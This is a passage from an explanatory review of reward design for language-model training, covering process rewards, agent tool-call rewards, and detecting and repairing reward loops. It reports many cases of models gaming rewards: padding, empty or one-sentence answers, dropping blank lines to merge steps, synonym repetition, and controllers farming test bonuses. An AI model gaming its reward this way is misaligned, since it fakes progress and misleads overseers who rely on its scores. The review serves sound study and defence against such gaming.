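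They trained three models on about 8,000 MATH problems. With plain summation, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training collapsed at training step 25, even when success rewards were included. By training step 80, its average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 percent before training to around 30 percent. With worst-step valuation, the same model reached 49.3 percent using step scores alone, compared with 48.3 percent using success rewards alone. Training with step scores also matched the MATH accuracy achieved with success rewards in about 30 percent as many training steps.

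The best average accuracy, 53.3 percent, came from combining step scores with success rewards on a tenth of the problems. This was 5 points higher than with success rewards alone, but almost all of that lead comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5 percent instead of 60. The lead on the other four averages about 0.6 points, so the gain in speed is better supported than the gain in final accuracy.

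Cheng and colleagues saw three kinds of reward hacking, and only the first depended on summing rewards. Steps that planned the solution scored higher than steps that did the calculation, so the model learned to plan without calculating. In one example, the model lists seven steps for simplifying a trigonometric expression, ending with an instruction to add up the results.

The second kind appeared when they compared each solution with a baseline that penalized solutions with more steps. The code split solutions into steps at blank lines, so the model stopped writing blank lines, and a long solution counted as a single step.

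In the third kind, the model wrote no solution. It answered "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or left the response empty. The process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a harmless opening gets a high score even if nothing comes after it. This happened in every run that used step scores alone. Worst-step valuation delayed it, in one run until training step 270, but didn't prevent it. Adding success rewards for a tenth of the problems prevented it.

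Success rewards can cause a different collapse. In a run with both kinds of reward and doubled step scores, Qwen2.5-7B trained normally until step 361. Then some very long, repetitive responses began to pass the answer check. The check covers only the answer, so training reinforced those entire responses, including the repetition. By step 365, rewards and accuracy had dropped sharply.

The repetition earned no reward itself and only accompanied a rewarded answer, so this isn't farming in the strict sense. Giving such responses no reward didn't help much, because the code detected repetition by looking for matching stretches of text and the model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms.

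### When the shortest solution scores best

A reward designed to prevent padding can encourage a model to stop early. If a solution is scored by its lowest-scoring step, adding a step can lower the score but never raise it. The same is true of the total reward under Clip. If the final answer isn't checked, a model can get the highest reward under either rule by writing one safe sentence.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American math competition. The only reward was the lowest score that a widely used process reward model gave to any step of the answer. Within 100 training steps, the model answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." and stopped. That sentence contains no error, so it earned the maximum reward of 1.0, while accuracy fell to zero.

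They also tried another process reward model and used only its score for the last step, which likewise removes the direct reward for adding steps. The reward rose above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4 percent, and the language model wrote elaborate, flawed reasoning. Its average score rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after. When they reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics, the score fell to 0.472, so 43 percent of the gain depended on wording. A model this small rarely solves AIME problems anyway, so the low accuracy alone is weak evidence against the reward. The drop after rewording is stronger evidence.

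A success reward encourages the model to attempt the problem, but it may be too weak an incentive on hard problems. Suppose a correct answer adds 5 and an honest attempt includes two doubtful steps that reduce the reward by a total of 0.4 under Clip. Attempting the problem then beats writing nothing only if the model succeeds more than 8 percent of the time, so an untrained model may get more reward by giving up, as in the lava pit example.

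Length penalties carry the same risk. *Beyond Token Length* (2025) warns that penalising the number of tokens (word fragments) a model writes can make it drop its reasoning entirely late in training. The paper instead penalises the number of steps, counting each paragraph as one. But Cheng and colleagues' models had already learned to merge steps by leaving out blank lines, so a lower step count need not mean shorter reasoning.

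Other rewards encourage a model to split its steps rather than merge them. The method in *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) rewards the part of a solution before its first error and finds the steps by looking for the words "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on. The paper acknowledges that a model could split one large step into many small ones to increase the amount of rewarded text. A reviewer can test whether a reward favors merging or splitting by scoring the same solution both ways and comparing the returns.

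### Step-level rewards in 2026

Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning needs process reward models. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) find in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that these models often help choose among finished solutions, but that outcome rewards alone may be enough for training. DeepSeek, the developer of R1, listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. Liu and colleagues consider it unclear whether the problem is fundamental or due to poor implementation.

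Designers who use step scores now have several ways to limit their total. *PRPO* (2026) describes adding the average step score to the outcome reward as common practice, and *rePIRL* (2026) averages the scores to reduce reward hacking. Averaging does not fix the weakness that Gao and colleagues found with repeated answer sentences. *PRPO* instead normalises the scores within each solution, and its experiments also penalise length beyond 1,024 tokens. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes another approach, which rewards each step for its progress instead of its correctness. A filler step that leaves the chance of success unchanged should then earn nothing, provided the estimates of progress are accurate.

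Some newer methods count the quality of the reasoning only when the answer is correct. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) first tested what happens without this condition. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on marks from another language model, which saw a reference solution and gave each whole solution 0, 0.5 or 1. The model learned to pad its solutions even though there were no step scores to add up. Accuracy on OlympiadBench rose to 44.0 percent by training step 300. The solutions then grew much longer, and after step 600 accuracy fell from 29.6 to 2.4 percent within 100 steps while the marks reached their maximum. By the end, the model wrote memorised filler unrelated to the question.

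Tan and colleagues suggest that the collapse began when the judge gave some long, wrong solutions a mark above zero. GRPO reinforces any solution that scores above its group's average, so a single such mark could lead the model to produce more of these solutions.

Their method, PAPO, therefore compares solutions separately by answer and, among the correct ones, by mark. Suppose two solutions in a group of four are correct, with marks of 1 and 0.5. Both score above the wrong ones on the answer check, and the first then scores above the second on its mark. A wrong solution, however long, gains nothing from its mark. PAPO reached 51.3 percent on OlympiadBench, compared with a peak of 46.3 percent for the answer check alone.

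Giving marks only to correct solutions still leaves some incentive to pad. When Tan and colleagues replaced the marks with a preference for longer correct solutions, accuracy rose to 47.0 percent and then fell to 40.5 percent. PAPO's solutions grew to about 4,600 tokens, but some of that length was probably useful. On problems that both models solved, 47.7 percent of PAPO's solutions included an explicit check of the work, compared with 22.7 percent after training on answers alone.

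Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, combine the two signals in one formula. If $q$ is a quality score between 0 and 1 for the whole chain of reasoning, the reward is

$$r = S\,(0.8 + 0.2\,q).$$

A wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns between 0.8 and 1, so padding can add at most 0.2, and only to a correct solution. Zhang and colleagues prove that the optimal policies for accuracy remain optimal under this reward. In practice, though, a model may have to choose between accuracy and style, and the reward can then favor a less accurate style. A style that is right 90 percent of the time with $q$ near 1 earns about 0.90 on average, while one that is right 95 percent of the time with $q$ near 0 earns about 0.76.

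Their reward improved average accuracy by up to 3.9 points over the answer check alone. Putting a step-level process reward model into the same formula also improved average accuracy over the answer check for all three models they trained, but by less.

Models keep repeating steps wherever repetition still earns reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained on dense rewards frequently repeat early steps that earn partial credit. Its scoring model flags these loops and subtracts 0.3 if the solution doesn't reach the exact answer. A looping solution that misses the exact answer but would otherwise score 0.9 therefore still gets 0.6, and one that reaches the exact answer can repeat steps without penalty.

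In *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026), a reward for longer reasoning led a model to write blank lines or identical steps, usually early in training. The reward could also cause a sudden collapse from which the model never recovered. The remedy was to give partial rewards at several length thresholds, so that the model lengthened its reasoning gradually.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar problem in training a model to write critiques, with a reward for matching human ones. The first reward measured how many of the human points the model covered, so the model wrote far too many critiques. A second version also penalised unnecessary critiques, but late in training the model repeated identical ones, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. The researchers then told the scoring model to check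 for repeated arguments first.

Models can also pad their reasoning without repeating themselves word for word. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), a reward for sentences that agree with a source text led the model to write true sentences that added no information. The paper penalises a sentence that is too similar to its closest match among the earlier ones. Adding up penalties for every similar earlier sentence would have punished long reasoning in which related steps are useful.

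Rewarding a model for the form of its reasoning doesn't always lead to padding. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined a model trained with a fixed bonus of 3 for writing at least three lines of reasoning. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, the model averaged 6.13 lines per solution. Correct solutions had more lines than wrong ones, and a larger share of their lines contained arithmetic, which is the opposite of what empty padding would produce. The bonus gave the model no reason to pad beyond the third line, because additional lines earned nothing.

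## Rewarding the turns and tool calls of language-model agents

A language-model agent works in turns. In each turn, the model writes text and often a tool call, such as a command to run a program's tests, and then receives the result. An agent may take dozens of turns before anyone can tell whether it has repaired the program or changed the right flight booking.

Rewarding a language-model agent only for finishing the task often teaches it nothing. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, calculate how often this happens under GRPO, which learns only from differences between attempts at the same task. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, all $G$ attempts in a group fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, and GRPO learns nothing from that group. With eight attempts, this happens in 66 percent of groups at a success rate of 5 percent, and in 92 percent at a rate of 1 percent. A single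 success helps only a little, because the seven failures all get the same negative signal, whether the agent nearly finished or did nothing.

Designers therefore reward single turns, tool calls or milestones. Whether an agent can farm such a reward depends on what a needless repeat earns:

| Reward | What repeating the call earns |
|---|---|
| A bonus for each call of a certain kind | The bonus again |
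| A reward every turn for the current state of the work | The same reward again |
| A milestone that pays once | Nothing |
| The change in a progress score | Nothing, if the work hasn't changed |

### A controller that kept running tests

In 2026, students at Stanford University trained a small neural network to direct a language model that repairs faulty Python programs. At each step this controller chose one of eight actions, such as editing the program, writing a new test, running the tests or stopping. An episode ended when the controller stopped or after 20 steps. The controller received a task reward of 1 if it stopped with all visible tests passing.

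A dense version of the reward added 0.05 for each new valid test, another 0.10 if the test caught the existing bug, 0.05 for each failing test that an edit fixed, and 0.02 for the first test run after an edit. It also subtracted 0.02 for repeating an action and made a few other small deductions. The students compared this with a reward that had no bonuses and subtracted a little at the end for the computation and test runs used.

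With the cost-based reward, the controllers ran tests on 8 percent of their steps and stopped on 19 percent, and their episodes averaged 5.2 steps. With the dense reward, they ran tests on 31 percent of their steps and stopped on 4 percent, and their episodes averaged 14.5 steps. The cost-based controllers solved about 78 percent of 29 held-out problems. The dense-reward controllers solved none in any of five runs, although in four of those runs they had solved 80 to 90 percent of a ten-problem sample early in training.

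The bonuses give the controller a reason to delay the repair. A new test can catch the bug only before it is fixed, and ten tests that catch it earn 1.5 in all, more than the reward for finishing. The students had already limited the test-run bonus to the first run after each edit, so running the tests again without an edit earned nothing more, but the controllers still failed. The students didn't remove the other bonuses one at a time, so it's unclear which of them the controllers were collecting.

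The score of exactly zero probably exaggerates the change in behaviour. In training, the controllers stopped on 4 percent of steps and episodes averaged 14.5 steps, so they still ended roughly half of their episodes themselves. In the final evaluation, however, they always took their most probable action, so they may never have chosen to stop, which had a probability of 4 percent. A controller that picked actions at random solved 48 percent of the problems.

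The experiment was also very small. The controller had 6,729 parameters, each run lasted about 4,000 steps, and the students tried only one set of bonuses. They also used the 29 problems to monitor training. The experiment is a clear example of bonuses crowding out the task, but it can't show how often this happens to full-sized language models.

### Paying for actions or for progress

Yi and Song (2026), in *HARNESSMDP*, explain in general terms why rewarding actions is risky. They study a similar controller, which controls when an unchanged language model observes, retrieves information, calls a tool, drafts, checks, revises or submits. The 1999 result carries over to this setting, so adding differences in potential to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged if the potential is zero at the end. A bonus for a pattern of actions, such as checking before submitting, can change which policy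 is best.

Suppose a draft earns a reward of 0.90 if the agent submits it at once and 0.85 if the agent checks it first, because checks sometimes lead to needless revisions. A bonus of 0.10 for checking raises the 0.85 to 0.95, so the agent checks. A single bonus of 0.02 raises it only to 0.87, so the agent submits at once. But if the agent can collect the 0.02 repeatedly and further checks do no more harm, three checks bring the total to 0.91, and the agent checks instead of submitting at once. A potential that is 0.10 higher after a check would add 0.10 for checking and subtract it on submission, so submitting at once would still earn more.

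Yi and Song avoid the problem by giving no intermediate rewards. They collect past runs, compare each run's final score $G_i$ with the average for the same task, and train the controller to imitate the better runs more strongly. Each run has weight $e^{A_i/\beta}$, where $A_i$ is its score minus the average and $\beta$ sets how much that difference matters. With $\beta = 0.1$, a run that scores 0.8 counts about seven times as much as one that scores 0.6 on the same task. Checking becomes more common only if it tends to appear in the better runs. However, every action in a run gets the same weight, so the controller also learns to imitate a pointless second check in a good run.

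The trained controllers achieved higher final quality than the original ones, by 18.2 points on customer-service tasks adapted from a public benchmark, 13.2 points on database tasks and 10.0 points on coding. These experiments show that final scores can be enough to train such a controller. They don't test the argument about bonuses, because no controller was trained with them.

### A 14-point loss with another cause

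Dense rewards can also do harm even when agents don't farm them. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained models to serve airline customers played by another language model. Their first dense reward gave 1.0 for a call that exactly matched a known correct action, between 0.5 and 0.99 for a partial match, 0.3 for looking something up and 0.1 for any other change to the database. It subtracted 0.1 for an error and 0.2 for a duplicate call.

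A model with 30.5 billion parameters solved 54 percent of the test conversations after training with this reward, compared with 58 percent before training and 68 percent after training on task success alone. An agent could farm this reward in principle, because four different lookups earn 1.2, more than a single correct action does, and the penalty applies only if the agent repeats a call.

But Modecrua and colleagues don't name repetition as a cause. They attribute 70 percent of the gap to the learning rate, which was three times as high in the run that rewarded only task success. That leaves about 4 of the 14 points for the reward and the way training used it. The runs also differed in length (187 training steps for the dense reward and 60 for task success alone), so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward.

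They estimate that most of the remaining gap arose because the dense reward spread the learning signal over turns that didn't matter. When task success was the only reward, 86 percent of the signal fell on turns with correct or partly correct actions. The dense reward cut that share to 47.5 percent, and over a quarter of the signal went to lookups and other database changes.

A small part came from training signals with the wrong sign. The training method added a signal for each turn's reward to a signal for the outcome of the whole conversation. In failed conversations, a lookup got about +0.05 from its own reward and −0.87 from the outcome. Training therefore discouraged necessary lookups that the designers had meant to encourage, whereas an agent farming the reward would have made more lookups.

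To fix this, they set each reward from data. They record whether each kind of call appears in a conversation, measure how strongly its presence correlates with success, and make the reward proportional to that correlation. They then check that the combined training signal has the intended sign, collect new conversations and repeat. Lookups were about equally common in successful and failed conversations, so their reward fell from 0.3 to 0. The reward for other database changes went from 0.1 to −0.1.

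Setting the lookup reward to zero also removes any reason to farm it. However, the measurement can't detect farming, because it records only whether a kind of call appears, not how often. A kind of call that helps once and wastes time on the next nine uses would still correlate with success.

The large model solved 69.5 percent of the test conversations with the calibrated reward and a modified way of combining the two signals. That is 1.5 points more than with task success alone, but the difference is only 3 conversations out of 200, which is too few to show that the calibrated reward is better.

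### Checklist items that pay once

Many requests, such as one for advice on a budget, have no single correct database state to compare with. In *CM2*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) therefore have a language model write a checklist for each user request from an example conversation. An item might be that the agent offered a cheaper van after finding that the requested one was over budget. The items for each request have weights that add up to 1, and some items count only after the agent has satisfied others.

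During training, a second language model judges after every step which checklist items the agent has satisfied. The agent receives a reward for an item when it changes from unsatisfied to satisfied and its prerequisites were already in place. Repeating a call therefore earns nothing, and the total reward from the checklist can never exceed 1.

That limit holds only if satisfied items stay satisfied. The formula compares only the states before and after a step, so if the judge marked a satisfied item as unsatisfied and later as satisfied again, the agent would be rewarded for it twice. Zhang and colleagues assume that each item changes only once. A reviewer should check that the code records which items have already been rewarded, especially if the judge makes mistakes.

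They compared assigning this reward to the whole conversation, to the agent's work on each user request, and to individual steps. Step-level rewards produced the fastest early progress but also the earliest and most severe collapse. Agents rewarded for the whole conversation learned more slowly but kept improving. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to errors by the judge and the simulated tools, which enter training more often when every step has its own reward.

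The way they assign step-level credit may also have contributed. When the agent satisfies an item, every earlier step at which that item was available gets credit too, because the work may have taken several steps. This reinforces a useless call along the way as much as the call that completed the item.

For their main results, they kept the detailed checklist but added up its rewards over the whole conversation. Their 8-billion-parameter model averaged 26.8 percent on a customer-service benchmark after reinforcement learning, up from 18.6 percent before. Further imitation training on the same data, instead of reinforcement learning, left the average at 18.4 percent.

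### Scoring progress in the agent's files

Tev, a set of environments built by Hu and colleagues, measures progress by inspecting the agent's files. It contains 1,170 tasks in areas such as data engineering, security and quantum computing. For each task, a program generates the complete correct result, such as a retailer's clean sales database. It then writes the data to input files and damages them in known ways, for instance by duplicating or removing records. The agent sees only the damaged files and the instructions. Because the correct output of every intermediate stage is known, the program can grade the files after each turn without a person or another language model.

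The grader divides the work into parts. In the retail task these include the database's structure, the table of sales, the links between tables and the totals. Each part $v$ has a weight $w_v$, and the weights add up to 1. Each part also gets a score $c_v(s)$ from 0 to 1 for the current files $s$, but counts only as much as the weakest part it depends on:

$$\Phi(s) = \sum_v w_v \min\{c_u(s) : u = v \text{ or } v \text{ depends on } u\}.$$

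If the links between tables are perfect but the sales table scores 0.4, the links count as 0.4 at most. An agent therefore can't collect credit for later parts while skipping earlier ones.

After each turn, the agent receives the change in $\Phi$ multiplied by 0.25. It also receives 1 if it submits files that pass a separate strict check. The changes cancel along the way and $\Phi$ starts at 0, so the total is

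$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{pass}] + 0.25\,\Phi(s_T),$$

where $s_T$ is the final state of the files. Suppose the agent completes the sales table and raises $\Phi$ from 0.26 to 0.69. It earns about 0.11. If it deletes the new work it loses 0.11, and if it rebuilds the table it earns 0.11 again, so the detour gains nothing. Running the same query twenty times leaves the files unchanged and earns nothing either.

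Ordinary potential-based shaping would set the potential to zero at the end, which would cancel the final-score term, 0.25 $\Phi(s_T)$. Hu and colleagues keep this term because without it every failed attempt would have a total reward of exactly zero, and the model would again learn nothing from a group of eight failures. They tested this on 24 groups of eight attempts at versions of the retail task. All 192 attempts failed, but the progress scores differed within every group. In one group, two attempts submitted an incomplete database, five ran out of room for text, and one built a complete database but never submitted it.

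In such a group, the progress score alone determines which attempts training reinforces, whatever its weight. An error in the score would therefore do the most damage on the hardest tasks.

Keeping the final score gives up policy invariance, but any successful attempt still earns more than any failed one, because a success earns 1.25 and a failure at most 0.25. However, a policy that succeeds less often can earn more on average. Suppose one policy passes 10 percent of the time and its failures reach an average progress of 0.95, while another passes 25 percent of the time and its failures reach only 0.05. The first earns about 0.34 on average and the second about 0.32, so training favours the first.

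Hu and colleagues derive a limit on this effect, equivalent to the earlier one for partial credit. With a weight of 0.25 on progress, the loss in success rate is always less than 20 percentage points. This limit doesn't help for a task that an agent could solve at most 15 percent of the time, because the loss couldn't exceed 15 points anyway. An untrained model with 27 billion parameters solved only 3.2 percent of the Tev tasks.

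### Trying to fool the scorer

Before adding a task, Hu and colleagues run automatic checks on it. One set consists of 14 attempts to get credit without doing the work. These include submitting empty files or correctly formatted files with almost no content, copying the input, writing in an answer that fits only one version of the task, and looking for the hidden solution. Every attempt must score 0 on both the progress score and the strict check.

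Other checks test whether the score matches the work done. The score has to lie strictly between 0 and 1 for partly correct files, rise to 1 over the steps of a known solution, and fall when something destroys finished work. Each component of the reward has to drop when the program damages what that component is supposed to measure. Rewording a correct answer without changing its meaning must not change the grade, and plausible but outdated answers must fail.

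The remaining checks are for errors in the task itself. Two independently written solutions must produce identical files. The solutions, the progress scorer and the strict check must not share code, so that a mistake in one doesn't carry over to the others. At least six versions of each task must differ, and neither the instructions nor the input files may contain the answer.

These checks cover more than a reviewer could do by hand for 1,170 tasks. The most important one for preventing farming is that the score must fall when work is destroyed, since otherwise the agent could earn credit for the same progress again. The 14 tricks cover only strategies the designers thought of, so passing them doesn't rule out a new one that a model discovers during training.

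### What training on Tev achieved

Hu and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on all the tasks and tested it on 18 computing and mathematics tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. Given five attempts per task, the model solved three tasks (17 percent) at least once before training and five (28 percent) after. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 also reach 28 percent, but with a single attempt per task. The trained model averages 16 percent per attempt, up from 12 percent before training.

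The improvement carried over to other benchmarks. On selected tasks from two versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, the success rate per attempt rose from 9 to 14 percent and from 4 to 10 percent. On an older version with shorter tasks, it rose from 76.4 to 79.4 percent. On the two harder sets, a larger model that started from a different base also improved, from 20 to 27 percent and from 29 to 37 percent.

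These gains come from the tasks and the reward together. To separate them, Hu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the same tasks with different rewards. On the 18 test tasks, its average graded score was 0.29 with the progress reward and 0.25 with task success alone, and it had also scored 0.25 before training. With the progress reward, it solved two tasks instead of one when given five attempts at each, and each training step took 9.0 GPU-hours instead of 16.7. The reduction in compute is substantial, but a difference of one solved task is weak evidence that the progress reward produces a more capable agent.

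Another version rewarded the agent after every turn for the level of $\Phi$ rather than for the change in $\Phi$. It reached the same average score of 0.29, but its attempts grew longer and more of them ran out of room before the agent submitted anything. One would expect this if the agent earned reward for leaving good files in place. However, this version also credited each turn only with its own reward, so the turns leading up to a successful submission got no credit for it. Either difference could have made the attempts longer.

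### Comparing the answer before and after a tool call

Some tasks leave no files to grade. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, train a model that answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. They want to reward a tool call only if it improves the answer. To measure this, they interrupt the model just before the call and make it give a short answer, then do the same after it has seen the result and reasoned about it. Each answer scores 1 if correct, −1 if wrong and 0 if missing. The value of the call is

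$$\Delta = r(\text{answer after}) - r(\text{answer before}).$$

A crop that turns a wrong answer into a right one scores 2, and one that changes nothing scores 0. If the model makes several calls, the second interruption comes after the last of them, so all the calls share one score. Ten identical crops therefore can't earn more than a single crop can, but the shared score doesn't show which crop helped.

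Adding the two scores instead of subtracting them lets the model game the reward in a different way, by writing its answer early so that the answers at both interruptions copy it. An early correct answer raises both scores equally, so it increases their sum but not their difference. With the sum as the reward, training accuracy rose quickly at first but ended below that of ordinary GRPO. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 67.5 percent with the sum and 72.0 percent with the difference.

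The difference resembles potential-based shaping, with the correctness of the current answer as the potential. Feng and colleagues claim only limited support from the 1999 theorem, calling the connection "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee". They rescale the scores within each group of attempts, and a forced short answer only approximates how promising the model's position is. Their method drops the extra signal when a call makes the answer worse, and relies on the reward for the final answer to discourage such calls.

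The signal also lacks two terms of full shaping, which would reward the improvement made before the call and subtract the last potential at the end. Without them, a model that is already right before the call scores 0 for it, while one that gives a wrong answer first and then corrects it scores 2. A model could therefore raise $\Delta$ by leaving its early reasoning unfinished, which lowers only the first score. Feng and colleagues give this signal a weight of 0.15, against 1 for the final answer, which limits the incentive but doesn't remove it.

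## Spotting a loop during training and repairing the reward

A reward can pass every check before training and still contain a loop nobody thought of. Designers can't spot the loop from the agent's return because, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out, the score goes up when a model games it. The paper advises designers to save every training episode in full, with a separate figure for each part of the reward and flags for suspicious behaviour. They can then investigate old runs without training again.

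### What farming looks like in the logs

Suppose a DoorKey agent earns 1 for reaching the goal at any time and 0.05 each time it picks up the key. It needs 10 steps to pick up the key and 30 more to reach the goal. Episodes last at most 640 steps, and there is no discounting.

| Behaviour | Reaches the goal | Task return | Full return | Share from pick-ups | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | yes | 1 | 1.05 | 5% | 40 |
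| Farm the key, then finish | yes | 1 | 16.05 | 94% | 640 |
| Farm the key throughout | no | 0 | 15.80 | 100% | 640 |

An agent that farms for the whole episode is easy to spot, because its full return rises while its task return stays at zero. An agent that picks up the key 300 extra times before finishing succeeds every time and gets a perfect task return, because this task reward ignores time. Its loop shows only in the length of its episodes and the share of its reward that comes from pick-ups.

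A designer should therefore plot the task return and the full return as separate curves, along with each reward term's contribution, the episode length, and the number of repeated states or tool calls. If the agent can end an episode itself, the designer should also plot how often it does, because the code-repair controllers that stopped finishing their work also stopped ending their episodes. Knox and colleagues recommend reporting the two returns separately. Only three of the eight driving papers with reward shaping that they examined closely reported any return.

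Each of these signs can have an innocent cause. For example, episodes also get longer when a walking robot stops falling over. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) describes six automatic detectors for different kinds of reward hacking. One divides the reward by a measure of the true objective and flags episodes in which this ratio is unusual. In the DoorKey example, the ratio rises from 1.05 to 16.05 when the agent farms before finishing. If the agent never finishes, the true return is zero and the ratio is undefined, so a designer should look at both returns as well as their ratio.

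On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, the detectors missed nearly one in five real cases and about one in five of their alarms was false, so someone still has to look at what the agent did. Shihab and colleagues chose the detection thresholds using the same episodes, so the detectors would probably do worse in a new environment.

In the large training run that *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes, the developers audited 10,000 to 100,000 sessions across 147 environments every one to three days. They searched for events that should be impossible, such as a session with two final results, and for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, which usually came from a constant answer. They also took the three highest-scoring sessions in each environment, rebuilt the agent's submitted work and checked what it did. This last check is probably the most useful for catching farming, because an agent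 that farms successfully should have some of the highest scores.

### Checking whether the loop earns anything

Before changing the reward, the designer should work out whether one lap of the loop yields a net positive reward. If it doesn't, something other than the size of the reward is causing the loop.

Chen and colleagues studied unrewarded loops, in which an agent repeats a tool call with the same arguments and gets the same result. Rerunning tests after an edit doesn't count as a loop if the result is different. On CodeGym, a benchmark of tasks that require many tool calls, the language model Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0 percent of tasks. When it had to summarise its history to save space, it looped in 57.3 percent.

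To find the cause, they took 300 moments from these runs and either kept or deleted the record of the latest call. The model repeated that call in 3.3 percent of samples when the record was there and in 48.8 percent when it was missing. Missing records therefore explain much of the looping, but not all, because in a quarter of the runs with summaries the model repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context.

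A penalty can also reduce loops that earn no reward. When Chen and colleagues trained the model with GRPO and penalised each looping call, the share of tasks with loops fell from 57.3 to 15.0 percent. Their own method, DeLoop, reduced it to 6.1 percent by pairing each looping call with the first later call that broke the loop, and training the model to prefer the later one. Each pair shows the model an alternative to the looping call, which a penalty does not. Both calls in the pair matter, since training only on the calls that broke loops left the share at 37.7 percent.

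The success rate hardly changed. It was 25.1 percent before training, 24.7 percent with the penalty and 25.9 percent with DeLoop, although DeLoop cut the average task from 15 steps to fewer than 5. A designer who watched only the success rate would have missed both the loops and the repair. The steady success rate also suggests that loops weren't the main reason this model failed. Runs with loops failed more often than runs without them, 85 percent against 68 percent, but difficult tasks may cause both looping and failure. In the larger Qwen3-32B, DeLoop reduced loops and raised the success rate from 37.7 to 44.8 percent.

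Blocking repeated calls does not remove an agent's tendency to attempt them. When software refused such calls and returned the earlier result, Qwen3-8B still tried to repeat a call in 71.3 percent of tasks, about as often as without the block.

A designer who penalises repetition must also avoid creating a new reward to farm. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Goh and colleagues (2026) subtract a fixed amount from the reward whenever a step returns an observation the agent has already seen in that episode. They give no reward for new observations, so the agent can't collect reward by seeking novelty. If all failed actions return the same message, every failure after the first is penalised, whichever action the agent tried. Dupty and colleagues report higher success rates and fewer invalid and repeated actions in a simulated household and a simulated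 online shop. Their rule could also penalise useful steps, such as going back through a familiar room to fetch something. Like a penalty on every step, it could teach the agent to end an episode early.

### Cutting the loop out of a recorded episode

If a loop seems to earn reward, the designer can check with a test from Knox and colleagues. The designer takes an episode with the unwanted behaviour, changes as little as possible to remove it, and compares the two returns. If the original earns more, the reward probably has a loophole. Cutting the 300 extra pick-ups from the DoorKey episode lowers its full return from 16.05 to 1.05, although the agent reaches the goal either way.

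The edited episode has to be possible in the environment. If the agent is in the same state before and after the loop, the rest of the episode can follow unchanged. If a hidden quantity differs, like the growing needs in Metoyer's version of DoorKey, the designer has to recalculate the later rewards. Discounted rewards also need recalculating, because everything after the cut happens sooner. If chance affects the outcome, the designer should compare averages over many episodes.

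When an agent farms until time runs out, the designer needs a second comparison. Removing the extra pick-ups leaves an episode that ends with the agent holding the key and a return of 0.05. This confirms that the extra pick-ups raise the return, but to find out whether farming gives a higher return than finishing the task, the designer has to add the missing route to the goal, which brings the return to 1.05. Breaking down the difference between this return and the farming episode's return by reward term then shows which term to repair.

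Sometimes an agent repeats a loop even though it would earn more reward in an episode without it, as some of Metoyer's agents did when they farmed the key. In that case, the designer should examine the training settings before changing the reward.

### Comparing saved checkpoints

These tests require a suspicious episode to start from. If nobody knows what to look for, comparing copies of the agent saved at different stages of training can show what has changed.

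Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on models trained with a rubric, a list of criteria that another language model uses to judge each answer. They planted a known weakness by adding 0.5 to the score of any answer with a certain feature, which was either particular words, a blessing, praise for the answer itself, or a fixed layout. They also kept the score without the bonus, so they could tell when the model began to gain from the feature instead of from better answers. This happened in six of eight training runs.

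They then gave an auditing agent the answers, prompts, rubrics and total scores from each run, but not the separate bonus. The agent compares early and late answers, guesses what has changed, counts how often the suspected feature appears, and narrows down when it became common. It is designed to raise no alarm if all its guesses fail when checked.

The best version detected the hacking in all six runs and dated its start to within 20 training steps on average. Monitors that judged one answer at a time missed it in three of the six, even when given the scores. Self-praise in a single answer may look harmless, but the change is obvious when it appears in most late answers and few early ones.

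The planted features all leave visible marks in the text, and each run contained only one. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the auditing agent would find a subtler fault, such as a persuasive but wrong argument, or several faults at once. All six runs in the comparison contained hacking, so they can't be used to measure the false alarm rate.

The judge scores each answer once, so none of these features is a loop. The comparison should still work for farming, and may be easier, since a program can count key pick-ups or repeated tool calls. The designer can run early and late copies of the agent from the same starting positions and compare the counts. A copy from before the farming began is also a good place to restart training after the reward is repaired.

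The designer needs a measure of the task that doesn't share the reward's weakness. One model scored 23.7 percent on a strict test of following instructions after training with a bonus for self-praise, and 33.3 percent after training without it. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares answers, the model trained with the bonus scored higher, 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge rewarded some of the same features as the training reward.

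### Repairs that fit only one way of training

The obvious way to fix a loop is to change a number in the reward, train again and repeat until the agent behaves as intended. All eight driving teams who described their process to Knox and colleagues worked this way. This may be why the published driving rewards contained no blatant loops, since the designers would have noticed and removed them.

However, tuning can produce a reward that works with only one algorithm or one length of training. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually test candidate rewards in short runs and then train the final agent for longer. The longer run gives the agent more time to find a loop that never appeared in the tests.

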